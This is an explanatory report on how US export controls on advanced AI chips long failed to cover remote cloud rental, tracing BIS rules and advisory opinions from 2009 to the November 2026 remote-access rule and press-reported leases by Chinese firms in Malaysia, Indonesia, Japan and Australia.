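# Renting AI chips abroad: remote cloud access and United States export controls

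## How chip export controls work and how computing power is rented

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. A seller needs a licence for certain destinations, buyers and uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences and writes and enforces the rules.

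A company does not have to own a chip to use it, though. Data centres around the world rent out computing power over the internet, and for years a Chinese AI company that could not buy H100s could rent them in a data centre outside China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips in data centres that supply such customers on a large scale. BIS says it is worried that rented chips can train models for military and intelligence work, including weapons design and cyber-espionage. The gap lasted so long because BIS had built its controls around shipments of goods, which rental customers do not receive.

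### What can trigger a licence

The rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Exporters have to work through a list of questions in the regulations, four of which matter here: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. For a sensitive item, a worrying destination, recipient or use can be enough on its own to require a licence.

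An exporter first checks the item's classification. BIS sorts sensitive goods by technical description into numbered classifications, and the most capable AI chips fall under 3A090. The exporter then looks up the destination. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the destinations that now require a licence for these chips are in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which are US lists of countries of concern. Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. The November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Buyers headquartered in the US can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the seller reports the transaction.

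An export may need a licence because of who the end user is, even when the destination alone would not require one. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that need a licence for most purchases. Since 17 November 2023, AI chips have also been subject to a headquarters test. As BIS explains in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), a seller needs a licence to supply a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company operates. BIS gave the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider with a data centre abroad. A Chinese company therefore could not avoid the control on purchases by taking delivery in Malaysia.

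The word "headquartered" can be read in more than one way. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents US chip companies, asked BIS whether it refers to a single fact, such as the place of incorporation, or depends on several ties to a country. The answer would determine, for example, whether a company registered in Singapore whose managers all work in Beijing counts as headquartered in Singapore or in China.

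Finally, an end-use control applies because of what someone will do with an item, and it can restrict an item that could otherwise go to the same place freely. One long-standing example covers parts for a supercomputer in China. These controls usually depend on the exporter's "knowledge", which in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable. Avoiding awkward questions therefore does not protect a seller, but BIS still has to show what the seller knew or had reason to believe.

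### After the first sale

Export controls still apply after delivery, because they would be of little use otherwise. BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* (2015) states that a US-origin item stays under the EAR however many times its owners resell it.

BIS's *Reexport* provision defines a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another. The term is slightly misleading, because a chip made in Taiwan is reexported when it is shipped to Japan, even if it has never been in the United States. BIS's *Transfer (in-country)* provision defines an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user within one foreign country. The item doesn't have to move, so a data centre in Johor that sells its servers to another firm in the same building makes an in-country transfer even if the servers stay in place.

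It is also unclear what counts as a change in end use. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to confirm that sending an authorised item elsewhere for repair or storage does not count as one. Renting makes this harder to decide, because a data centre can change tenants every week while its owner, servers and address stay the same.

Foreign companies have practical reasons to follow the reexport rules. BIS can impose civil penalties on a firm that breaks them, and it can also cut the firm off from US exports altogether. For a cloud company that depends on Nvidia, losing access to US exports would probably be worse.

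### How US rules reach chips made abroad

Nvidia designs the H100 in the United States but does not manufacture it. According to its datasheet (NVIDIA, 2024), the chip has 80 billion transistors and is made using a process from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer. A chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia never crosses a US border, so the US government needs another basis for controlling it.

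According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a foreign-made product generally falls under the EAR if controlled US components make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for a few destinations such as Iran and Cuba. For chips, the more powerful tool is the foreign direct product rule, which applies based on how a manufacturer made the item, regardless of its share of American parts.

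A chip can fall under that rule in two ways. It may be the direct product of specified US technology or software, such as programs for designing circuits. Or it may come from a factory where some essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself the product of US technology or software. Advanced chip factories depend heavily on American design programs and machinery, so practically every AI chip that Nvidia and its main competitors sell falls under the rule. The advanced computing version of the rule applies to chips sent anywhere in the world, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept this scope.

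A chip can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. For example, the foreign direct product rule gives BIS authority over an H100 going from Taiwan to a German company in Germany, but the seller needs a licence only if another part of the regulations requires one for that destination, user or use.

### Measuring a chip

The main test for classification 3A090 is a number called total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

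TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second at its theoretical peak. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI models consist largely of this step repeated. The formula includes a 2 because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so the speed on a datasheet normally includes the doubling already. In practice, one can multiply the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their values are added together.

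The H100's TPP is calculated from a lower speed than the one NVIDIA advertises. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a model's numbers. BIS counts only the performance without sparsity. *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, published by Spheron, a company that rents out the chip, lists that speed as 989 trillion. Multiplying 989 by 16, the number of bits, gives a TPP of about 15,800.

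The H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but the numbers are half as long, so its TPP is the same. The formula includes bit length so that a maker cannot lower the TPP by quoting a different precision. At 64 bits, the chip performs only 67 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 4,300. When the TPP differs between precisions, the highest value counts, so the H100's stays at 15,800.

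A second number, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only logic made on a modern process. It catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could string together in large numbers. The thresholds combine the two:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
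| b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the top threshold. A data-centre chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 falls under paragraph a if its area is about 270 square millimetres or less, under paragraph b if it is larger than that but no more than 500, and under neither if it is larger still. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside both paragraphs if their TPP is below 4,800, which exempts many gaming products. Paragraph c covers the fast memory that sits beside AI chips.

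BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced this layout in October 2023, replacing a more complicated one. Related classifications cover servers and other equipment containing such chips, so an H100 is still controlled when it is installed in a computer. TPP can also be added up across machines. The November 2026 rule does this, setting a threshold of 12,000,000, or roughly 760 H100s, for a data centre's supply to the customers in question.

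### Who owns what in a rented data centre

Someone who rents computing power usually sees a price list and a login page. Behind these there may be several companies.

The building that houses the chips may belong to a property or data-centre firm that never handles them and earns its money from floor space, cooling and electricity. Electricity is a large part of what it sells. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, according to NVIDIA, so a thousand of them can need up to 700 kilowatts, not counting cooling and other equipment.

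A different company can own the servers inside. It buys them from a manufacturer, typically with four or eight H100s in each, and leases space and power for them in the building. Ordinary export control applies at the time of this purchase. The seller checks the destination and the buyer, which takes possession of the chips.

The cloud operator runs the software that divides up the machines, admits customers and bills them. The largest cloud companies often provide everything themselves, including the data center building. A neocloud, a cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips, more often owns the servers and rents the space. A reseller may also take a block of capacity from the operator and find customers for it. The company that owns the chips may then have no contract with the people using them and may not know who they are.

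"Lease" can mean different things in reports about this business. A lease of a hall in a data centre gives the tenant space for its own servers, and if the tenant is Chinese-headquartered, the headquarters test still applies to the chips it needs for them. A lease of servers or cloud capacity lets the customer use chips that someone else has already imported.

### What crosses the network

Suppose an AI developer in Beijing rents a thousand H100s in Malaysia. It signs a contract, perhaps through a subsidiary in Singapore, that specifies the number of chips and the rental period. The operator sends login details. The developer's engineers connect from their desks, upload their training program and data, and start the run. During the run, they monitor measurements and save copies of the model at intervals. At the end, they download the model's weights, the numbers it has learned, which make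 up the model together with some fairly short program files. They can then delete everything from the rented machines and run the model in China on whatever chips they have.

The chips have to be close together, but the customer can be anywhere. Inside a server, H100s exchange data at up to 900 gigabytes per second, according to NVIDIA, which is far faster than any ordinary internet connection. The trained model is small by comparison. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fills one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry in under 15 minutes. Training data can be much larger, but it only has to be sent once.

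### Clusters, hourly rental and hosted models

Arrangements for using someone else's chips vary in how much they give the customer. At one end, a single customer rents a dedicated cluster of hundreds or thousands of chips, connected by fast links, for months or years. Developers use these clusters to train large models. The customer often gets the machines nearly bare and installs its own software. The operator knows how many chips it has supplied and for how long, but may know little about what they are computing. The H100 also has a feature called confidential computing, which isolates a customer's data and programs while they are in use.

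Hourly cloud rental gives customers the same kind of control over smaller amounts of computing power. Spheron advertises H100s by the minute with no contract, and NVIDIA lets operators split a single H100 among up to seven users. Hourly rentals and long-term contracts are both infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies raw capacity and the customer decides what to run. In practice, they differ in scale and in how well the two sides know each other. A neocloud negotiating a three-year contract for thousands of chips has time and good commercial reasons to find out who its customer is. A provider that rents out one chip for an afternoon through a website may have little more than an email address and a card number, and a determined customer can open many accounts.

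Using a finished model through an interface is different from renting chips. A person who types a question into a chatbot sets off a computation on an AI chip, but the provider chooses the model and keeps its weights. The customer cannot run its own program or train its own model on those chips unless the provider sells that as a separate service. A developer who collects enough of the chatbot's answers can use them to train a different model, but needs other chips to do so.

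A company can rent chips and offer a hosted model to its own customers at the same time. For example, a Chinese developer might rent a cluster in Malaysia and use it to run a model that answers questions from customers in Europe. Any count of the computing power Chinese companies obtain abroad has to include clusters like this one, even though they are not used for training.

### Where the two systems part

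In 2024, a Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese parent could have bought the same thousand H100s without a licence. Malaysia was not then a destination that required one, the company passed the headquarters test, and running a commercial cloud service was not in itself a prohibited use. The company could then have rented the whole cluster to the Beijing developer. If the developer had tried to buy the chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, the seller would have needed a licence. By renting, the developer could have trained the same model at the same speed without any controlled item going to a Chinese company.

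BIS had in fact taken a position on this long before anyone was renting H100s. As the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 held that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November 2026 rule, presents the change as bringing remote access further into line with the controls on physical shipment. ("Super Intelligence" is the present administration's term for AI.)

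A regulator could also control the model weights that a customer produces on rented chips. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, tried this. It created a classification for the weights of certain advanced models, and BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to match, treating a data centre full of controlled chips much like a factory and the weights as its product. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the classification. That leaves the chips as the point of control, and a chip licence does little to restrict renting unless it takes account of who will use the chips remotely.

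## Why the 2022 and 2023 rules did not reach rented chips

The gap goes back to a letter of 13 January 2009, in which BIS answered a company's questions about "grid" and "cloud" computing, then a fairly new business. The letter was an advisory opinion, which explains how BIS interprets the regulations on the facts an applicant has described.

### The 2009 opinion

The applicant described companies that let customers store data or run programs over the internet on the companies' computers, and said these companies cannot see what a customer is running. It asked whether the service was subject to the EAR if no controlled software or technology was transferred.

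BIS answered that supplying computing capacity was not an export, because the company does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. The computer stays where it is, and the customer gets only the use of it, which is a service. However, sending the customer controlled software to install would be an export, as would providing unpublished manuals or technical advice on using the system.

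Because the service was outside the EAR, the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. The provider was also not the exporter of the results. BIS reasoned that a customer who downloads the output of a computation is the main beneficiary of that transfer, so the provider is not responsible for the transfer unless it is acting as the customer's agent. A customer abroad could not be the "exporter" either, since the EAR used that term only for someone in the United States. For an AI developer in Beijing, the output would be a trained model, and no classification covered model weights until January 2025. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out that BIS's early opinions covered few situations and left the burden of compliance on cloud users.

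The applicant also asked about a restriction on remote use that BIS already had. Under a licence exception called APP, sellers could ship certain computers without a licence on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not later get access to them, even over a network. BIS decided that this condition did not apply to a cloud where a job might run on any of many machines and nobody could tell which. That reasoning does not fit a dedicated AI cluster well, because an operator that leases a thousand particular H100s to one tenant knows which machines the tenant is using. Still, BIS did not write a similar condition into the chip rules of 2022 or 2023.

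The lawyer DeButts (2014) counts three opinions on cloud services from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the last from November 2014. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) considers software that customers use on the seller's server without downloading it. It applies the 2009 reasoning that no software is exported, because the user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. Foreign governments could therefore use certain restricted encryption software on a server in the United States without a licence.

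The 2014 letter, which lawyers usually describe as reaffirming the 2009 one, did so only in passing. BIS took its earlier ruling on computing capacity as given and extended it to software. Neither applicant had asked about a customer renting thousands of processors for months, and BIS had warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. It could therefore have treated AI clusters as a new case without contradicting itself.

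### The October 2022 rule

Four parts of the October 2022 rule might seem to apply to a Chinese AI developer that rented H100s in Singapore in early 2023.

The first control, on the chips themselves, required a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security to export, reexport or transfer them "to or within" China. These chips had gone to Singapore, and they stayed there when the developer logged in from Beijing. The foreign direct product rule for AI chips now covers them wherever they are sent, but it was narrower then. It applied if the seller knew that the chips, or a product containing them, were destined for China. A chip sent from a factory in Taiwan to stay in a data centre in Singapore did not meet that test.

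BIS also restricted sales for use in supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100,000 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, or twice that at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is about the volume of a hall 20 metres square with a 3-metre ceiling. About 1,500 H100s reach the 64-bit threshold, so a large rented cluster could easily qualify. But the control covered only supercomputers in or destined for China. The developer's own computers in Beijing did not bring the Singapore cluster under the control. BIS explained in 2023 that computers linked over the internet across long distances do not make up a supercomputer.

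The controls on "US persons", who include American citizens, permanent residents and companies, can apply to services and to goods outside the EAR. In October 2022, BIS told US persons that they needed a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at factories in China, for example by delivering or servicing foreign-made equipment. It added no comparable requirement for computing, so this requirement did not cover an American engineer who kept the Singapore cluster running for a Chinese tenant.

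Finally, BIS tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. Many more foreign-made goods now needed a licence if one of the 28 was a party to the transaction, for example as purchaser or end user. Most Chinese developers were not on this list, and it was less clear whether the rule covered chips rented by those that were. BIS later wrote that a listed company counts as a party if the goods are ultimately for its use, which could be read to include chips that a Singapore firm bought specially to serve iFlytek. However, BIS was answering a question about components and did not discuss use over a network.

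The chip control also had a larger gap. It applied only to chips going to China, so a Chinese company could have its Singapore subsidiary buy them outright.

### The October 2023 rule

A year later, BIS cited press and other public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It responded in two ways.

The 2023 rule extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to most countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. One reason BIS gave was Chinese access to foreign data centres. A local cloud company in those countries now needed a licence for its chips. BIS would normally grant it, but would presume against an application for a buyer headquartered in China. The licence requirement let BIS check who was building a data centre, but the extension did not cover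 Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan.

For the rest of the world, BIS introduced the headquarters test, which depended on whether the seller knew that the chips were going to a company headquartered in China. BIS said it wanted to stop such companies from setting up cloud services abroad where Chinese developers could keep training their models. But the test applied only to the company that received the chips, so a Chinese developer could still train the same model on chips that a Malaysian company had received.

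BIS's account of transfers in the same document suggests that chips were not "destined for" a Chinese company just because the seller knew the company would rent them, although the words could be read that way. BIS wrote that sending a machine to a repair shop or a warehouse is a transfer because another party receives it. If a technician comes to the machine instead, there is no transfer as long as the authorised user keeps possession and control. By the same reasoning, an owner who lets a tenant log in to servers in the owner's own racks has not transferred them. A tenant that took custody of the servers would have a weaker case, whatever the contract called the arrangement. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* confirms that the controls did not bar this kind of remote access before November 2026.

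### The same cluster, bought and leased

Suppose a Beijing developer's Malaysian subsidiary had bought a thousand H100s in early 2023 for a data centre in Johor. The seller would not have needed a licence, because the chips were going to Malaysia and the parent's location did not yet matter. The seller would have had a problem only if it knew of something more, such as a plan to send the chips on to China.

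If the subsidiary placed the same order in December 2023, the seller had to apply for a licence because the subsidiary's parent was in Beijing. The new test applied to what the seller knew at the time of an export or transfer, so it did not require the subsidiary to give up chips it already had.

Now suppose that a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent buys the thousand chips and leases the whole cluster to the subsidiary for three years. As in the earlier example of the Malaysian cloud company, neither the purchase nor the lease needed a licence under either rule.

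| Arrangement | Early 2023 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The subsidiary buys the chips | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| A Malaysian company buys the chips and leases them to the subsidiary | No licence needed | No licence needed |

In this example, the October 2023 rule still made smuggling less likely, because a tenant that only logs in cannot smuggle chips into China the way a subsidiary that owns them could. But the rule did little to prevent the developer from training its model, since the leased cluster would work just as well.

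The developer did not have to go to Malaysia, because a chip in a US data centre can serve a customer in Beijing without leaving the United States. The 2014 opinion also dealt with a server in the United States.

### The limits that did apply

Providers still needed a licence for some services. BIS noted in 2009 that a US person needed one for any service they knew would directly assist missile work in or by a country in Group D:4, which includes China, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. By 2022 the restrictions also covered nuclear weapons and military intelligence. BIS could also notify a US company that a particular activity needed a licence because it might support one of these uses. Treasury Department sanctions, unlike most of the EAR, commonly restrict services, and BIS warned the 2009 applicant that it might also need a Treasury licence for some countries and customers.

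These limits caught few ordinary rentals, because they depended on what the provider knew. A provider was not allowed to ignore strong signs of weapons work, but it often could not see what its customers were running, and a Chinese company training a general-purpose model might give no such signs. BIS wrote in October 2022 that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made it harder to tell what goods were for, which weakened controls that depended on knowledge. For advanced chip factories, it therefore required US persons to get a licence even when they could not determine the precise end use of the chips. It did not do the same for computing services, and its May 2025 guidance applying the weapons and military-intelligence limits to AI training still depended on what the provider knew.

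The limits on services applied to US persons. A Malaysian cloud company was not a US person, even if it employed Americans. BIS considered such a company responsible for an American employee's breach only if it knew both that the employee was a US person and that they were breaking the rules.

### What BIS asked the public

BIS received 43 public comments on the October 2022 rule. One commenter warned that Chinese users could get around the supercomputer controls by moving their work to rented machines in other countries, possibly including the United States. The commenter cited BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2011 and asked the agency to make its intentions clear. The commenter added that even close US partners might supply such access unless governments agreed on a common control. BIS replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern and was still considering how to respond through regulation.

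BIS then asked the public what further rules it might need for customers who use infrastructure as a service to develop large AI models with dangerous capabilities. It suggested that thresholds for a model's size, training computation or training data might identify the models of concern, and raised the possibility of know-your-customer requirements. It also asked cloud companies how they would recognise a customer who was developing such a model, and how BIS could regulate them with the least change to their business processes. The 2009 applicant had said that a provider cannot see what its customers run, and any rule based on the type of model would have to overcome that limitation.

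BIS's second question was about a technical alternative, in which a group of up to, say, 256 AI chips could exchange data freely but could send or receive no more than 1 gigabyte per second to or from anything outside the group. H100s inside a server exchange data hundreds of times faster than that, so the cap would make it very hard to combine many groups for a large training run. BIS offered to exempt products with this cap from the chip controls. If the cap worked, it would limit renters as much as owners, and nobody would have to check who was renting the chips.

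The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the deadline for comments from 18 December 2023 to 17 January 2024, and the Semiconductor Industry Association filed its comments on the last day. The association, whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, answered five of the seven questions and left out the one about cloud access. That question was mainly for cloud companies and the association represents chip makers, so the omission is little evidence of what cloud companies thought. The association did object to the technical alternative, arguing that foreign buyers would avoid American chips with built-in restrictions over concerns about privacy and US surveillance.

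The association's complaints about the headquarters test also apply to rental. It wanted "headquartered" to mean organised under a country's laws, which a seller can look up. It asked whether a seller could rely on a customer's website or needed a signed certificate, and whether it had to check again later in case the headquarters moved. Chip makers face these questions with each buyer, and if BIS had extended the test to rental, cloud companies would have faced them with every customer, including people who rent one chip for an afternoon. If BIS had also adopted the association's definition, a Chinese developer that moved its legal parent to Singapore would have passed the test.

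### Oversight or choice

The October 2022 rule looks more like an oversight. In its long explanation of the rule, BIS discussed supercomputers, chip factories and listed companies but did not mention rented computing. BIS was also in a hurry, later explaining that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts. It said it had issued the rule in interim form partly because it expected some unintended effects. The rule did not even stop Chinese subsidiaries abroad from buying chips, which BIS can hardly have intended. But BIS had written down its view of cloud services more than once, so someone there presumably knew that a control on shipments would not affect them.

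By October 2023, BIS could not plausibly have overlooked rented chips, because it had read the commenter's warning and the reports of Chinese companies using foreign data centres. It closed the purchase route but still allowed rentals while it asked for advice. Another of its questions suggests that it was wary of burdening ordinary cloud business. Concerned that its definition of a supercomputer might cover a growing number of commercial data centres, it asked how to keep the control on machines that support foreign governments while excluding purely commercial ones. Doubts about whether the law allowed BIS to regulate remote access, which Congress later took up, may have added to its caution.

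BIS could have acted sooner despite the 2009 opinion. Although the opinion held that renting out a computer is not an export, selling an AI chip to a cloud company abroad is one, and BIS could restrict that sale based on who would use the chip. Under the headquarters test, the need for a licence already depended on what the seller knew about the recipient. BIS could have made it also depend on what the seller knew about the customers renting the chips, as it did in November 2026.

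## Leases in Indonesia, Japan and Malaysia

In 2025 and 2026, journalists traced several large leases to the Chinese companies INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance, and to a developer in Beijing that they did not name. A few details come from shipping records, company registers or the companies themselves. Most of the rest comes from unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times.

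### Hard drives in suitcases

The unnamed developer's case shows in the most detail how remote training worked. Huang and Lin (2025) reported in the Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* that four of the developer's engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The developer had rented about 300 servers containing advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. With four or eight chips in each server, that would be about 1,200 to 2,400 chips.

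The engineers flew because they thought sending 80 terabytes of data over the internet could take months. A 10-gigabit line would carry it in about 18 hours, so they must have expected a connection of only about 100 megabits per second. Before leaving, they spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, since major changes would be hard to make once the data was abroad. The results they brought home, including the model's weights, came to several hundred gigabytes, around 1% or less of the volume they had taken out.

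The developer had used the same data centre in July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. Later that year, Nvidia and its vendors began stricter audits of who was using their chips. The data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. In 2024 the engineers had carried all the drives in one piece of luggage, but in 2025 they split them among four suitcases to avoid raising suspicion at Malaysian customs.

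Huang and Lin cite a corporate registry document for the Malaysian company's directors and parent company. They rely on people involved in the developer's planning for their account of it. A week after the story appeared, Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

Despite the secrecy, the lease probably did not need a US licence. The chips stayed in the data centre, and the engineers moved only data and model weights. BIS had briefly had a control on weights but never enforced it. The developer and the data centre operator may have worried more about Nvidia's vendors, who could refuse to sell the operator more chips even if the lease was legal.

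Other Chinese companies were making similar arrangements. Huang and Lin report that a Beijing technology firm took over a lease of 200 AI servers in Malaysia that the data centre had originally intended for an American cloud company. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told them that remote access by Chinese companies was "something we were consistently concerned about".

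### INF Tech in Indonesia

INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. The Journal published its investigation of the company's lease on 12 November 2025, according to *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* (2025), a notice from Mayer Brown, the law firm where Kendler is now a partner.

In California, Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a server maker. Aivres sold 32 racks of them to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million. Each GB200 rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, for a total of 2,304. Indosat operates the chips in Jakarta, and INF Tech uses them remotely. The $100 million, about $43,000 per chip, is the price of the hardware, not INF Tech's rent.

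Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, citing the Journal's investigation, reports that Aivres found INF Tech as a tenant before Indosat bought the racks. Aivres, which exported the chips, therefore knew that a Chinese company would use them. If knowing the tenant were enough to make chips "destined for" a Chinese company, Aivres would have needed a licence.

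Lawyers nevertheless considered the deal legal, according to Tom's Hardware. That fits the narrower reading of the headquarters test, which applies only to the company that takes possession of the chips. Exporting the chips to Indonesia did not require a licence in 2025, and Indosat is an Indonesian company. INF Tech's stated business did not obviously involve weapons or military-intelligence work, which would have required a licence in any country.

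Press summaries differ on where the chips ended up. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that they reached China, whereas Tom's Hardware places them in Jakarta. Moving them to China would have been a reexport that needed a licence, so the difference matters legally. The Jakarta version is more plausible, because the arrangement depended on INF Tech using the chips remotely.

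The seller, Aivres, has ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that BIS put on the Entity List in March 2023 over allegations that it had worked on supercomputers for the Chinese military. Aivres dropped the Inspur name after the listing, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the American broadcaster. It kept the same offices and staff, according to Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times.

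PC Gamer reports that Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company, while Asia Times calls Aivres Inspur's US subsidiary. Aivres itself was not on the Entity List, and Kommersant reports that it holds Nvidia's highest partner status. Nvidia's sale to Aivres took place inside the United States, so it was not an export. If the onward sale to Indosat had needed a licence, Aivres would have had to apply for it. Different rules would have applied if Aivres had bought chips on Inspur's behalf, because Inspur was on the Entity List.

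### Tencent in Japan and Australia

Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, rented chips through Datasection, a Tokyo company that moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure in 2024. Datasection owns Blackwell chips in a data centre near Osaka and rents them out, according to Benzinga (2025), which cites a Financial Times report from December 2025.

Datasection won more than $1.2 billion in contracts from one large customer for a significant portion of its 15,000 Blackwell chips. Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to Nvidia Blackwell AI chips* quotes a Financial Times report in which people familiar with the matter identify the customer as Tencent, which dealt with Datasection through a third party. An article reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, names the third party as NowNaw, another Tokyo company, and says Datasection uses such partners to protect information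 about its clients.

Many of the chips may not have been in Japan. Lee and Chen, in *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster*, report that Datasection agreed to buy 1,250 servers from Inventec, a Taiwanese manufacturer, for a site in Sydney. The servers contain 10,000 B300s, a later Blackwell model. If the 15,000 chips include these, only about 5,000 were outside Sydney. Barron's reported that Tencent was a client of Datasection's data centres in Japan and Australia, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell chips reach China's Tencent via Japanese cloud service*.

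Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, said the Sydney cluster would serve one of the world's largest cloud providers, a description that fits Tencent and several other companies. When asked about Tencent directly, he answered, "I don't say yes; I don't say no." The evidence that Tencent is the tenant is therefore weaker than the evidence for the hardware, although two newspapers reported it from their own sources.

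Exporting the chips to Japan or Australia did not require a licence, and Datasection is headquartered in Tokyo. Datasection said its projects complied fully with all applicable laws. Ishihara later said that the US Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved the use of the chips, according to MEXC. The claim about the department is hard to interpret, since a lease of this kind did not require its approval. Ishihara may have meant an informal assurance, or a licence for some other part of the business.

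A short seller, who profits if a company's share price falls, attacked Datasection over its links to Tencent and to First Plus Financial Holdings, a Singapore-based investor owned by a Chinese national. Datasection was raising 50 billion yen by issuing warrants, which are rights to buy new shares, to First Plus. Ishihara said First Plus did not want to control Datasection and had given up its voting rights to avoid scrutiny under Japan's foreign-exchange law. Even if First Plus had taken control, a parent run from Singapore would have passed the US headquarters test, whatever its owner's nationality.

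The parties also prepared for the rules to change. Datasection can cancel the agreements if US rules on China tighten again.

Tencent later signed a much larger lease with an American company, Oracle. Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, reports that Tencent is renting about 100,000 AI chips in Oracle's data centres in Southeast Asia for five years. The story again came from the Financial Times, according to ServerNews' *Tencent арендовала 100 тыс. чипов у Oracle чтобы ускорить развитие своих ИИ-систем* (2026), which dates the agreement to earlier in 2026. Neither company has disclosed the type of chip. The $7 billion price works out at $14,000 per chip per year, or about $1.60 an hour, which Downing puts at 43% below the standard rate for an H100.

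ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (October 2026) reported that Tencent would pay an estimated 30% in advance and use the chips to train its next AI models and automated agents. It also noted that US rules still allowed such leases. Although Oracle is an American company, the limits on services by US persons did not cover ordinary AI training.

### ByteDance in Malaysia

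ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had been leasing servers with H100s in Malaysia since February 2025 from Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company. The Journal reported in March 2026 that the two were planning a far bigger cluster. According to Reuters, which relayed the story on 12 March, the cluster would have about 500 Blackwell systems with roughly 36,000 chips and would probably cost more than $2.5 billion.

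Aivres was again the seller, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. The systems were GB200 racks like the ones Indosat bought, and Aolani would own and operate them. ByteDance planned to use them for AI research and development outside China and to meet growing demand from customers worldwide. It was also considering more than 7,000 B200s, another Blackwell model, at a data centre in Indonesia. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports that the Trump administration had recently relaxed its limits on chip sales to China but had kept the ban on Blackwell chips.

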